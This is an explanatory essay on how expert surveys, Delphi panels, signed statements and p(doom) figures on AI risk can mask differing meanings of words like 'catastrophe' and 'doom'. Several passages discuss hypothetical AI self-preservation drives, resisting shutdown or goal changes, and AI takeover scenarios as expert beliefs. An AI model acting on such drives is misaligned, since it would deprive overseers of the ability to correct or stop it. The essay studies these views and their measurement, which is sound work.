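# When expert consensus on AI risk hides disagreement about what the words mean

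## How an expert's answer becomes a consensus figure

Research on AI risk deals mostly with events that have not happened, so researchers cannot work out a rate from past catastrophes. Instead, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting judgements or probabilities from experts where data are scarce. The result is usually a single figure, either the share of experts who agree with a statement or an average probability of disaster. Readers tend to take this figure as a measure of what the field believes, which is justified only if experts who gave the same answer meant roughly the same thing by it.

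Most of these figures come from four kinds of instrument. One is the signed statement, a fixed text that people either sign or don't, which produces a list of names. The best-known example is the single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

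On an agreement scale, respondents rate a fixed statement by choosing from ordered answers, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements on a five-point scale, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the paper's abstract).

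Experts answer a probability question with a number, often their p(doom), which is their stated probability that AI causes a disaster for humanity. There is no standard definition of the disaster, the period or the conditions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives another typical wording: what are the odds of a major AI catastrophe in the next five years?

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer anonymously in rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-round panel of 272 experts held in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody takes new measures against them.

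### From the question to the answer

The standard account of how people answer survey questions comes from Roger Tourangeau, who wrote it in 1984 for a project on what survey researchers could learn from cognitive science (*Background Papers*, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues). In this account, a respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement if the question needs one, and fit that judgement to the available answers.

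Tourangeau's example is a survey that asks people whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. One person takes "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before, while another counts back fourteen days. People can remember two similar visits as one. Someone who remembers a visit but not its date has to estimate it, and emotionally vivid events tend to seem more recent. When they finally answer, people may still be unsure whether a phone call counts, or may leave out a visit because they are embarrassed.

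These problems arise even when the question has a true answer that a researcher could look up in the clinic's records. There is no such record for an expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe, so two experts can diverge at any of the four steps and nobody will catch it by checking.

First, two experts may understand the same question differently. They may attach different outcomes to the word "catastrophe", or make different assumptions about what governments will do in the meantime. Saeri and colleagues tried to define the word for their panel with a written scale, on which catastrophic harm began at, for example, a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss, with a parallel description for intangible harms. They still warn that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm and neglected others, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. For example, authoritarian lock-in,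 which they list as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million. They also asked about a future with "pragmatic" measures against AI risk. They deliberately kept that description short, and accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

On one topic, the team could see that experts had interpreted the question differently. When asked who was responsible for dealing with risks to AI welfare, some experts thought of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans. The ratings alone would not have shown this difference, but the team learned of it from the written comments and left the ratings out of its main charts.

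When a question is about the future, experts mostly recall arguments and scenarios, and which ones they recall depends on what they have read. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Defining terms more carefully would not close this kind of gap, because the two sides are drawing on different evidence.

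At the judgement step, experts who know different amounts can give the same number. Lohn gives the example of an expert who says 25%. The expert may have all the evidence needed, with a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe. Or the expert may know almost nothing, and the little evidence available happens to divide in the same ratio. Both would answer 25%, but a policymaker would want to treat them differently.

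The expert then has to choose a box on a form. An expert who thinks a 5% risk is plenty to worry about ticks "strongly agree", while a colleague who also estimates 5% ticks the middle box. Sometimes the right box is missing. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts complained that they could mark "very low confidence" but not "I don't know", a distinction they considered very important. They also thought that differences in how they each read the questions might have influenced the results, which is some evidence that the problem is not limited to AI.

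The four steps are an idealisation. Respondents skip some of them and may settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found the model still productive but conceded that it neglects motivational and social sources of error. That omission probably matters for AI experts, some of whom have a public position to maintain, but the model is good enough for tracing where meanings diverge.

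### Disagreement about words and disagreement about the world

Some of the differences above concern only what a word covers. *Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, opens with a case from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

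Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly from that. Asking people for definitions is a poor way to find out, since people often can't say what they mean by a word. Chalmers proposes a test that avoids definitions:

1. Ban the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree, where this disagreement is part of the original one. Roughly, settling the new sentence either way should settle the old one too.
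3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there is none, it was about the word.

If two people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet had to stop using the word "planet", they would probably have nothing left to argue about. But if two people arguing over whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe had to stop using the word "catastrophe", they may still disagree over whether AI will have killed a million people by 2100. That disagreement is substantive, meaning that it concerns facts or values and remains after they have agreed on what the words mean. If they agree on every claim they can state without the disputed word, their disagreement was verbal. The sentence "AI is likely to cause a catastrophe" can be the subject of a substantive disagreement between one pair of people and a verbal one between another, and many disputes are a mixture.

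The test has an exception. If a language's only moral word were "good", people banned from using it could not state a moral dispute even if the dispute were real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and confined to very basic concepts. "Catastrophe" and "doom" are hardly basic in that sense, because English has many other words for describing deaths and the collapse of governments.

A verbal dispute can still matter in practice. Chalmers points to law and contracts, where a good deal can depend on what a word covers. In AI risk, Saeri and colleagues observe that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. Where such a rule is in force, people who agree on every forecast still have good reason to argue about how bad an outcome must be to count as a "catastrophe".

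### Two experts who both say 10%

Chalmers mentions in passing that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal, as when two people agree to the same sentence because they understand a key word in it differently. This is a problem for consensus figures, which count both people as agreeing.

Two experts, A and B, might both answer 10% when asked "How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100?", even though A was thinking of an event that kills at least a million people and B of human extinction. Neither reading is unusual. The Delphi panel's threshold was a million deaths, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harm to about a tenth of humanity and reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity never recovers.

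Suppose we avoid the word and ask both experts about both outcomes. A gives 10% for a million deaths and 0.1% for extinction. B gives 10% for extinction and, say, 40% for a million deaths, which must be at least as likely because extinction would also kill a million people. Their estimates for extinction differ by a factor of 100. This is a hidden disagreement, in which people give the same answer to a question they understand differently and would give different answers if someone made it precise.

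Two experts' answers can match or differ, and so can their views, which gives four combinations. In the table, A still reads "catastrophe" as a million deaths and answers 10%, and only B changes.

| Case | B's chance of a million deaths | B's chance of extinction | B reads "catastrophe" as | B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, same view (real agreement) | 10% | 0.1% | a million deaths | 10% |
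| Same answer, different view (hidden disagreement) | 40% | 10% | extinction | 10% |
| Different answer, same view (verbal disagreement) | 10% | 0.1% | extinction | 0.1% |
| Different answer, different view (substantive disagreement) | 0.1% | 0.001% | a million deaths | 0.1% |

A survey records only the last column. Real agreement and hidden disagreement both produce answers of 10% and 10%, with a mean of 10%. Verbal and substantive disagreement both produce answers of 10% and 0.1%, with a mean of about 5%. The mean alone doesn't show whether the experts' answers differed, since two experts who both said 5% would produce nearly the same mean as one who said 10% and one who said 0.1%. Mixed cases can be worse. If B put extinction at 5% and a million deaths at 30%, B would be far more worried than A about both outcomes, yet would give the lower answer.

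A larger panel does not help. Suppose every expert on it holds exactly A's view, and a share *s* of them read "catastrophe" as a million deaths while the rest read it as extinction. The panel's mean is then

*s* × 10% + (1 − *s*) × 0.1%.

If every expert uses the looser reading, the mean is 10%; if half do, it is about 5%; if none do, it is 0.1%. The mean can therefore vary a hundredfold among people who disagree only about what one word means. A reader who sees only the mean can't work out how many experts used each reading or what probability they assigned under each. Surveying more experts makes the mean more precise but doesn't solve this problem, and neither does reporting an error margin. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval measures the uncertainty in the panel's average,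 not what the experts pictured. When the team compares its results with forecasting tournaments that had estimated 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, it notes that its own threshold was lower, at a million deaths rather than 800 million. Some of the gap must come from the different definitions, but the two sets of figures can't be used to work out how much.

Percentages of agreement have the same weakness, and Field's results include a real example. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, because a person can think a danger deserves attention and also think people exaggerate it. But the 77% includes both this person and someone who considers the danger badly underrated.

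If experts are like other people, they are unlikely to notice unprompted that they mean different things by the same words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They asked each question twice and had participants guess how many people in a hundred would give the same answer. Participants matched their own earlier answers 88% of the time and another participant's about half the time. Yet across most levels of actual agreement, they expected roughly two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. The participants were members of the public judging animals and politicians, and similarity ratings measure meaning only indirectly, so the figures won't transfer to AI researchers, but the overconfidence may well transfer.

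When experts give different numbers, people have a reason to ask why. Saeri and colleagues say one merit of a Delphi panel is that experts who differ only because they misunderstood a definition can revise their answers in the next round. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river rehabilitation, suggests that when expert judgements vary, it may be best not to merge them but to work out what follows from each. Both remedies depend on the answers being visibly different. A and B both answered 10%, so the difference in what they meant would go unnoticed unless their written reasons happened to reveal it or a researcher asked how each had understood the question, as in a cognitive interview.

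## Signed statements and agreement scales

When experts sign a statement or rate it on an agreement scale, they are responding to a sentence someone else wrote. They can accept it, reject it or (on a scale) pick a point in between, but they can't change what it covers. Suppose each expert has some level of worry, *w*, and reads the sentence as requiring at least some level, *t*. They agree if *w* ≥ *t*. The researcher records only the agreement, not *w* or *t*, so the share who agree can rise because experts have become more worried, or because a new wording lets more of them read the sentence as requiring little worry.

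### How a sentence collects agreement

Field's headline figure is that 77% of respondents agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The statement doesn't specify how concerned they should be. A researcher could agree with it while thinking that the whole profession should drop its current work, or only that everybody should read a paper on the subject once a year. Field writes in the results table that researchers should "consider" the risks, but in the discussion that the same 77% believe people should take them seriously. Even someone who dismissed the risks after thinking about them for an afternoon would have done what the weakest wording, "consider", requires.

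Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, handled this better. They asked 2,778 researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved, and for six scenarios more than half chose "substantial" or "extreme". Respondents may differ on where "substantial" ends and "extreme" begins, but the scale at least separates the mildly concerned from the alarmed.

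Words like "some" and "may" make a statement even easier to agree with. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that "some AIs (now or in the future) may be moral patients", meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Read literally, the statement is false only if no AI could ever be one. Someone who sees even a 2% chance of such an AI in the next two centuries should therefore agree. Field calls the result a moderate consensus that future AIs may deserve this status, which is accurate, but a reader who overlooks the "may" will think respondents agreed to a stronger claim.

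The subject of a survey statement can be vague too. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Of 475 researchers, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". TechSpot reported this as doubt about adding more computing power and data to current models. On that reading, a sceptic is only forecasting that bigger versions of the 2025 models won't be enough. But "approaches" could also include training models by trial and error on hard problems, or letting them use software tools, in which case the sceptic is forecasting that AI research needs an idea it doesn't have yet. Field put a similar statement to experts, that existing machine-learning paradigms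 can produce AGI, and 27% agreed. Field defined AGI as AI better at STEM research than the best human scientists, but "paradigm" is no clearer than "approach".

The meaning of "current" also changes over time. In July 2026 Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that frontier labs were very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Zhao was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. Someone who answered "very unlikely" in 2025 could still defend that answer by saying that the labs have done more than scale. That defense is fair if they had computing power and data in mind when they answered, but somewhat self-serving if they meant deep learning as a whole. The 76% presumably includes both groups.

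Only 17% agreed with another of Field's items, "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", which contains two claims. Someone who thinks that safety work slows progress but is time well spent, which is not an unusual view, has to disagree with the item. Field interprets the low figure as disagreement that safety work slows progress, which ignores the claim about wasting time. Industry respondents rejected the item slightly more firmly than safety researchers did (averages of 1.86 and 2.14, where 1 is strong disagreement). The gap is small enough to be chance, but it would be odd if the item measured support for safety work. It makes more sense if some safety researchers believe that safety work slows progress.

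Some items contain a comparison without stating the baseline. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 69% of researchers wanted society to prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time, up from 49% in 2016. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the figure was 70%, which The Decoder reported as "broad consensus". Respondents to this question compare the priority they want with the priority they believe exists, but they aren't asked to state either. If safety research had grown between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and respondents had noticed, a nearly unchanged share saying "more" would mean that they now wanted a larger amount. Two people who both want 5% of AI research to go to safety will also give different answers if one believes the present share is 1% and the other believes it is 10%.

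"Too fast" has the same gap, because someone can think AI is moving too fast for schools, for the power grid or for human survival. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five polls of the American public in which 55% to 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, particularly when they are in a hurry or have no firm view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Field mixed worried statements with reassuring ones, which helps reveal this because a person who agrees with everything will give conflicting answers. Some respondents may have done so, since 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which means at least 19% agreed with both that and the "should be concerned" item.

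They may have had a consistent view, or they may have agreed out of habit. A consistent view is possible because some respondents worried about dangers that don't require AGI. One wrote that the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically. Another thought it a misconception that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms such as growing inequality. To tell the two explanations apart, Field would have needed to give half of the sample the opposite sentence, that researchers need not be concerned, and see whether about 77% disagreed with it.

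Other figures grow after the experts have answered, when somebody combines answer categories. Combining "agree" with "strongly agree" hides only how strongly people agree, but some combinations merge support for different policies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier AI development. That figure would be true whether nearly all of them wanted slightly longer gaps between new models or nearly all of them wanted a ban. People do distinguish between slowing and stopping when they can choose between them. The headline of CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, was that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Field's questionnaire likewise offered "we should never build AGI" and "eventually, but not soon" as separate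 answers.

A headline can even add a judgement that respondents never made. More than 80% of 350 foreign-policy experts told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that they expected AI governance to be fragmented. CFR put this under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing". But a respondent could expect fragmentation and welcome it, because it lets countries try out different rules. Another answer supports the heading better, since only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

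### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About a tenth replied, and two-thirds of those were academics. Field counted the answers and also looked at which beliefs went together, linking two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance.

The linked beliefs formed two groups. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Experts closer to the tool view wanted AGI sooner and knew less of the safety literature, while those closer to the agent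 view were more likely to work on safety. Field describes these as two worldviews among experts, but the method groups beliefs, not people, and with correlations of this size, many experts could hold some beliefs from each group.

The averages for each profession show how much the "should be concerned" item hides. The scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
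|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

On average, all three professions agree with the first statement. Safety researchers disagree with the second, and their average is two points away from industry's. The average industry respondent agrees that researchers should be concerned and agrees, almost as strongly, that people exaggerate the risks. I'd want a bigger sample before relying on the results for safety researchers.

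The averages in it are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven such respondents, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study.

Field's other widely quoted figure concerns instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal, because each of these helps it reach the goal. The argument doesn't require anyone to have designed the system to want to survive. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the concept, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it "well" or "a fair amount", and at least 37% had heard of it.

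Knowing the term is also different from accepting the idea. Of the experts surveyed, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs, so some accept something like the conclusion without knowing the term. But "spontaneously" fits the argument badly, because the argument derives these drives from the pursuit of some other goal. An expert who knows the argument well could therefore reject the item, while one who knows the idea only from films could accept it. Neither the 51% nor the share who know the term measures how many experts find the argument convincing.

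Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is moderate at best. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but one might expect some effect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle.

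### A private estimate against a private tolerance

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, comes close to asking for both *w* and *t*. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of them current or former US government staff. Respondents estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe and gave the level of risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes that limit as the threshold respondents would set for pushing on to maintain US leadership in AI.

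An official who estimates a 1% risk and would accept 0.1% is counted in the 61%, as is one who estimates 40% and would accept exactly 40%. An official who estimates 40% but would accept 50% is not counted, despite being far more pessimistic than the first. Only one respondent in four gave a double-digit probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. If the same people answered all these questions with the same catastrophe in mind, at least 36% of them had reached their limit with an estimate below 10%. Low tolerance may therefore explain more of the 61% than high estimates do.

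This is still a better question than whether somebody "should be concerned", because a decision about whether to proceed depends on both the estimated risk and the tolerance for it. Most of the problem is in the summaries. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experts as "deeply split" on how much risk is acceptable, so the majority agrees only that the risk, by each person's own estimate, is at least as high as that person's own threshold. They also write that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, which ignores everyone who rated the two as equal. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, and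 the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. A chart plotting each respondent's estimate against their tolerance would have left much less room for such misleading summaries.

### Two texts that people signed

A signed statement gives readers no way to record disagreement, and nobody counts those who read it and declined to sign. The description of the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins with "Experts agree", but a list of signatures can show only that the signers agree.

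The part of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence that people usually leave out places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". "Alongside" could mean that AI deserves equal effort or only that it belongs on the same list, and governments don't put equal effort into pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't give a probability, explain how extinction would happen, or specify who should do what. It could be signed by someone who wanted a moratorium or by someone who wanted their own company to build AGI first because they trusted it more than its rivals. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, and their companies went on building more capable models, which was consistent with the sentence whether or not it was wise.

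*Pacing the Frontier* is longer and more specific. Its 1,171 signers include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support work with other countries on technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. They give their reasons cautiously, saying that companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". Signing strictly commits someone only to the view that the means of slowing down should exist, not that anyone should use them yet.

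Reporters differed over what the signers had asked for. The Decoder noted that they called only for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause. Information Age reported that they had "begged the US government to slow down AI development".

76 signers added personal comments, which make it possible to compare the text with what some of them had in mind.

| Signer | What the comment supports | Reason given |
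|---|---|---|
| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | Coordination mechanisms, which labs should start designing voluntarily | A "possible need" as automated research speeds up progress |
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | Coordinating to slow down the race | Survival, given a runaway "intelligence explosion" |
| Matthew Rahtz, Google | Much better coordination | Catastrophic harm from AGI |
| Christian Ryan, Anthropic | An effort with US support | The liberties of the free world and the prosperity of all |
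| Laura Weidinger, Google | Introducing AI intentionally | A race without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest |

Schulman and Gao are the furthest apart. Schulman thinks coordination may turn out to be necessary, while Gao thinks survival depends on slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said Gao and some other OpenAI signers "went further" than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said companies might have to pace development. Only about 6% of signers left a comment, and people with strong views are probably more likely to write one. The comments therefore can't show how common each position is, but they do show that people with all of these positions could sign the same text.

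The meaning of "pace" then shifted. In July it described something that the world lacked the tools to do. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that the industry should slow down. Two days later, when TechRadar published *Pacing The Frontier*, the phrase stood for a slowdown that Elon Musk supported, Donald Trump rejected and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called fearmongering. An employee who had signed in July because the tools seemed worth having, and whose views hadn't changed, was now on a list that many readers would take as a call to slow down.

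### Agreeing on an act for different reasons

These texts may be meant to make shared concern public rather than to measure opinion. The Center for AI Safety presented its sentence partly as a way to create common knowledge, so that researchers who worried in private would learn how many others did too. Schulman gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. A short, loose sentence suits this purpose because each added detail gives somebody a reason not to sign.

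People can also be right to agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. One person wants to protect an endangered species because nature matters in itself, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. They can protect it together without settling who is right. Sunstein also discusses the opposite case, in which people accept an abstract principle, such as a constitutional guarantee of equality, but disagree about what it requires. This can be useful too, but it only postpones the argument about what to do.

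One can find out which kind of agreement a statement represents by asking whether the signers would recognise a specific action as what they requested. Suppose the US government paid for joint research with other countries on how to verify how much computing power each lab uses for training. Gao, Schulman and Ryan could all regard that as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, and their different reasons would cause no problem. If the government instead ordered a six-month halt, Gao would probably be pleased, but nothing in the statement or in Schulman's comment commits Schulman to supporting it. Sunstein's defence therefore applies to the request for tools but not to Information Age's version of what the signers wanted.

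The extinction statement does worse on this test. If a government subsidised its most careful lab so that the lab stayed ahead, some signers would think the risk was falling and others would think it was rising. They agreed on a principle, which was enough to put extinction on the political agenda but not enough to support a particular policy. Disagreement over policy may well be wide. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks are real and which remedies are promising. It predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority" for now, but suggests that dialogue would bring a consensus closer.

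Coordination also depends on what people expect each other to do, and a signature on a loosely worded statement gives them little basis for those expectations. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge, under which researchers would halt capabilities work together once an agreed condition held. Signing would put them at risk of real personal loss, so it would be stronger evidence of what they were prepared to do than asserting that research should slow down. The pledge would presumably also attract fewer signatures than a loosely worded statement.

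Neither defence works for a survey item. Field's respondents weren't coordinating with anyone, and their 77% is useful only if it measures something. The defences also fail when someone treats a list of signatures as a measurement. Field writes in the abstract that AI labs and scientists have called for action "citing existential risks comparable to nuclear war". But the signers of the 2023 sentence had put AI alongside nuclear war as a priority, and a person can do that while thinking one is far more likely than the other.

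## Which outcome experts mean by extinction, catastrophe or doom

Lists of p(doom) figures can mix estimates of very different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, warned that some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Scribner then listed Elon Musk's 20%, Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% and Dario Amodei's 10% to 25%, describing Amodei's as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" and leaving the other two undefined. A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and included the same 10% to 25% from Amodei in a table of p(doom) figures. Readers of that article would think Amodei was estimating the chance of extinction.

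### Five studies, several disasters

The researchers who ran the five main studies defined their outcomes, but they chose different ones. In its surveys of machine-learning researchers, AI Impacts asks about extinction or something comparably bad. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest with 169 participants, had separate questions about extinction and about a catastrophe that most people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for what divided them. It also runs a standing panel of AI experts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. Saeri and colleagues ran the fifth study, a Delphi panel.

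The last two columns of the table apply each definition to two invented cases. In the first, AI helps somebody engineer a virus that kills a billion people in two years, and society then recovers. In the second, AI systems take permanent control of the world without killing anyone.

| Study | Outcome | Period | Does the virus count? | Does the takeover count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None in the basic question | No | Probably |
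| Tournament: extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | No | No |
| Tournament: catastrophe | 10% of the world's population dies within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Yes | No |
| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years | Beginning before 2100 | No | No |
| Expert panel | More than 10% of the world's population dies within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Yes | No |
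| Delphi panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Yes | Probably |

Someone certain that the virus scenario would happen and that AI would never take over could answer close to 100% on the expert panel and close to 0% in an AI Impacts survey. Someone certain of the bloodless takeover might reverse those answers.

In the adversarial collaboration, "collapse" means that for at least a million years, either the world's population stays below a million or its annual output stays below $1 trillion, about 1% of the 2022 level. A war that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors rebuilt within ten thousand years.

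### What a higher threshold does to a number

To see how much the threshold alone can matter, suppose that a forecaster's probability falls with the square root of the death toll. This curve is invented, as is the starting point of a 10% chance of more than a million deaths. The chance of more than *x* deaths is then

10% × √(1,000,000 ÷ *x*).

A threshold of 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's population, is 800 times a million. The square root of 800 is about 28, so the forecaster gives it a probability of 10% ÷ 28, or about 0.35%. The forecaster's probability for the deaths of all eight billion people is about 0.11%. Someone comparing the 10% with the 0.35% could easily think they came from an alarmed expert and a calm one, though the same forecaster gave both at the same time.

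Real forecasters' curves will differ from this one and from each other. People who mainly expect accidents and misuse, where small disasters are far more common than large ones, have steep curves. If their probability is inversely proportional to the death toll, 10% for a million deaths becomes 0.0125% for 800 million. People who mainly fear a superintelligent system that would kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone have almost flat curves, and might give 10% to a million deaths and 9% to 800 million. The two groups would give the same probability for a million deaths, but their probabilities for 800 million would differ by a factor of 720. A study that used only the lower threshold would miss this substantive disagreement.

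So no single factor converts one study's estimates into another's. On the square-root curve, the Delphi experts' 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities would become about 0.76% at 800 million deaths, still more than twice the highest tournament figure that Saeri and colleagues compare it with (0.35%). On the steeper curve it would become 0.03%, well within the tournaments' range. Both conversions also treat the 21.5% as if it covered only deaths, which it doesn't.

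Asking the same people about two thresholds helps show the shape of the real curve. The expert panel's median forecast for 2050 was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For one that kills a tenth of humanity, it was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. The second death threshold is about 16 million times higher, but the probability is only 12 to 62 times lower, whereas on the square-root curve it would be about 4,000 times lower. The comparison is rough, partly because an event can meet the first definition without killing anyone. Still, it suggests that many of these experts don't think of AI disasters as ordinary accidents that get steadily rarer with size. Their written reasons show that they disagreed about the step from small disasters to large ones. Some expected an early disaster to lead to protective rules before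 a larger one could happen.

### What an "or" adds

When a study joins two outcomes with "or", the probability can only go up or stay the same. It goes up by the chance that the second outcome happens without the first:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A).

How much a broader definition of doom adds to an estimate depends on what a person expects AI to do. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, estimated an 11% chance that an AI takeover kills most humans, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. The last category includes permanent dystopias and unwise commitments that nobody can undo. A journalist could have reported any of the three figures as Christiano's p(doom).

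Christiano's estimate doubles if it covers any AI takeover rather than only one that causes mass death, because he thought AI systems might care about humans slightly, enough to leave them alive. A broader outcome makes less difference to the estimate of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He has given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so extinction makes up at least three-quarters of the total.

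Because AI Impacts' question covers extinction or "similarly" severe disempowerment, respondents also have to decide which kinds of disempowerment qualify. If AI systems ran everything and people lived long, comfortable lives with no say in anything important, some respondents would call that severe, some wouldn't, and a few might call it a good outcome.

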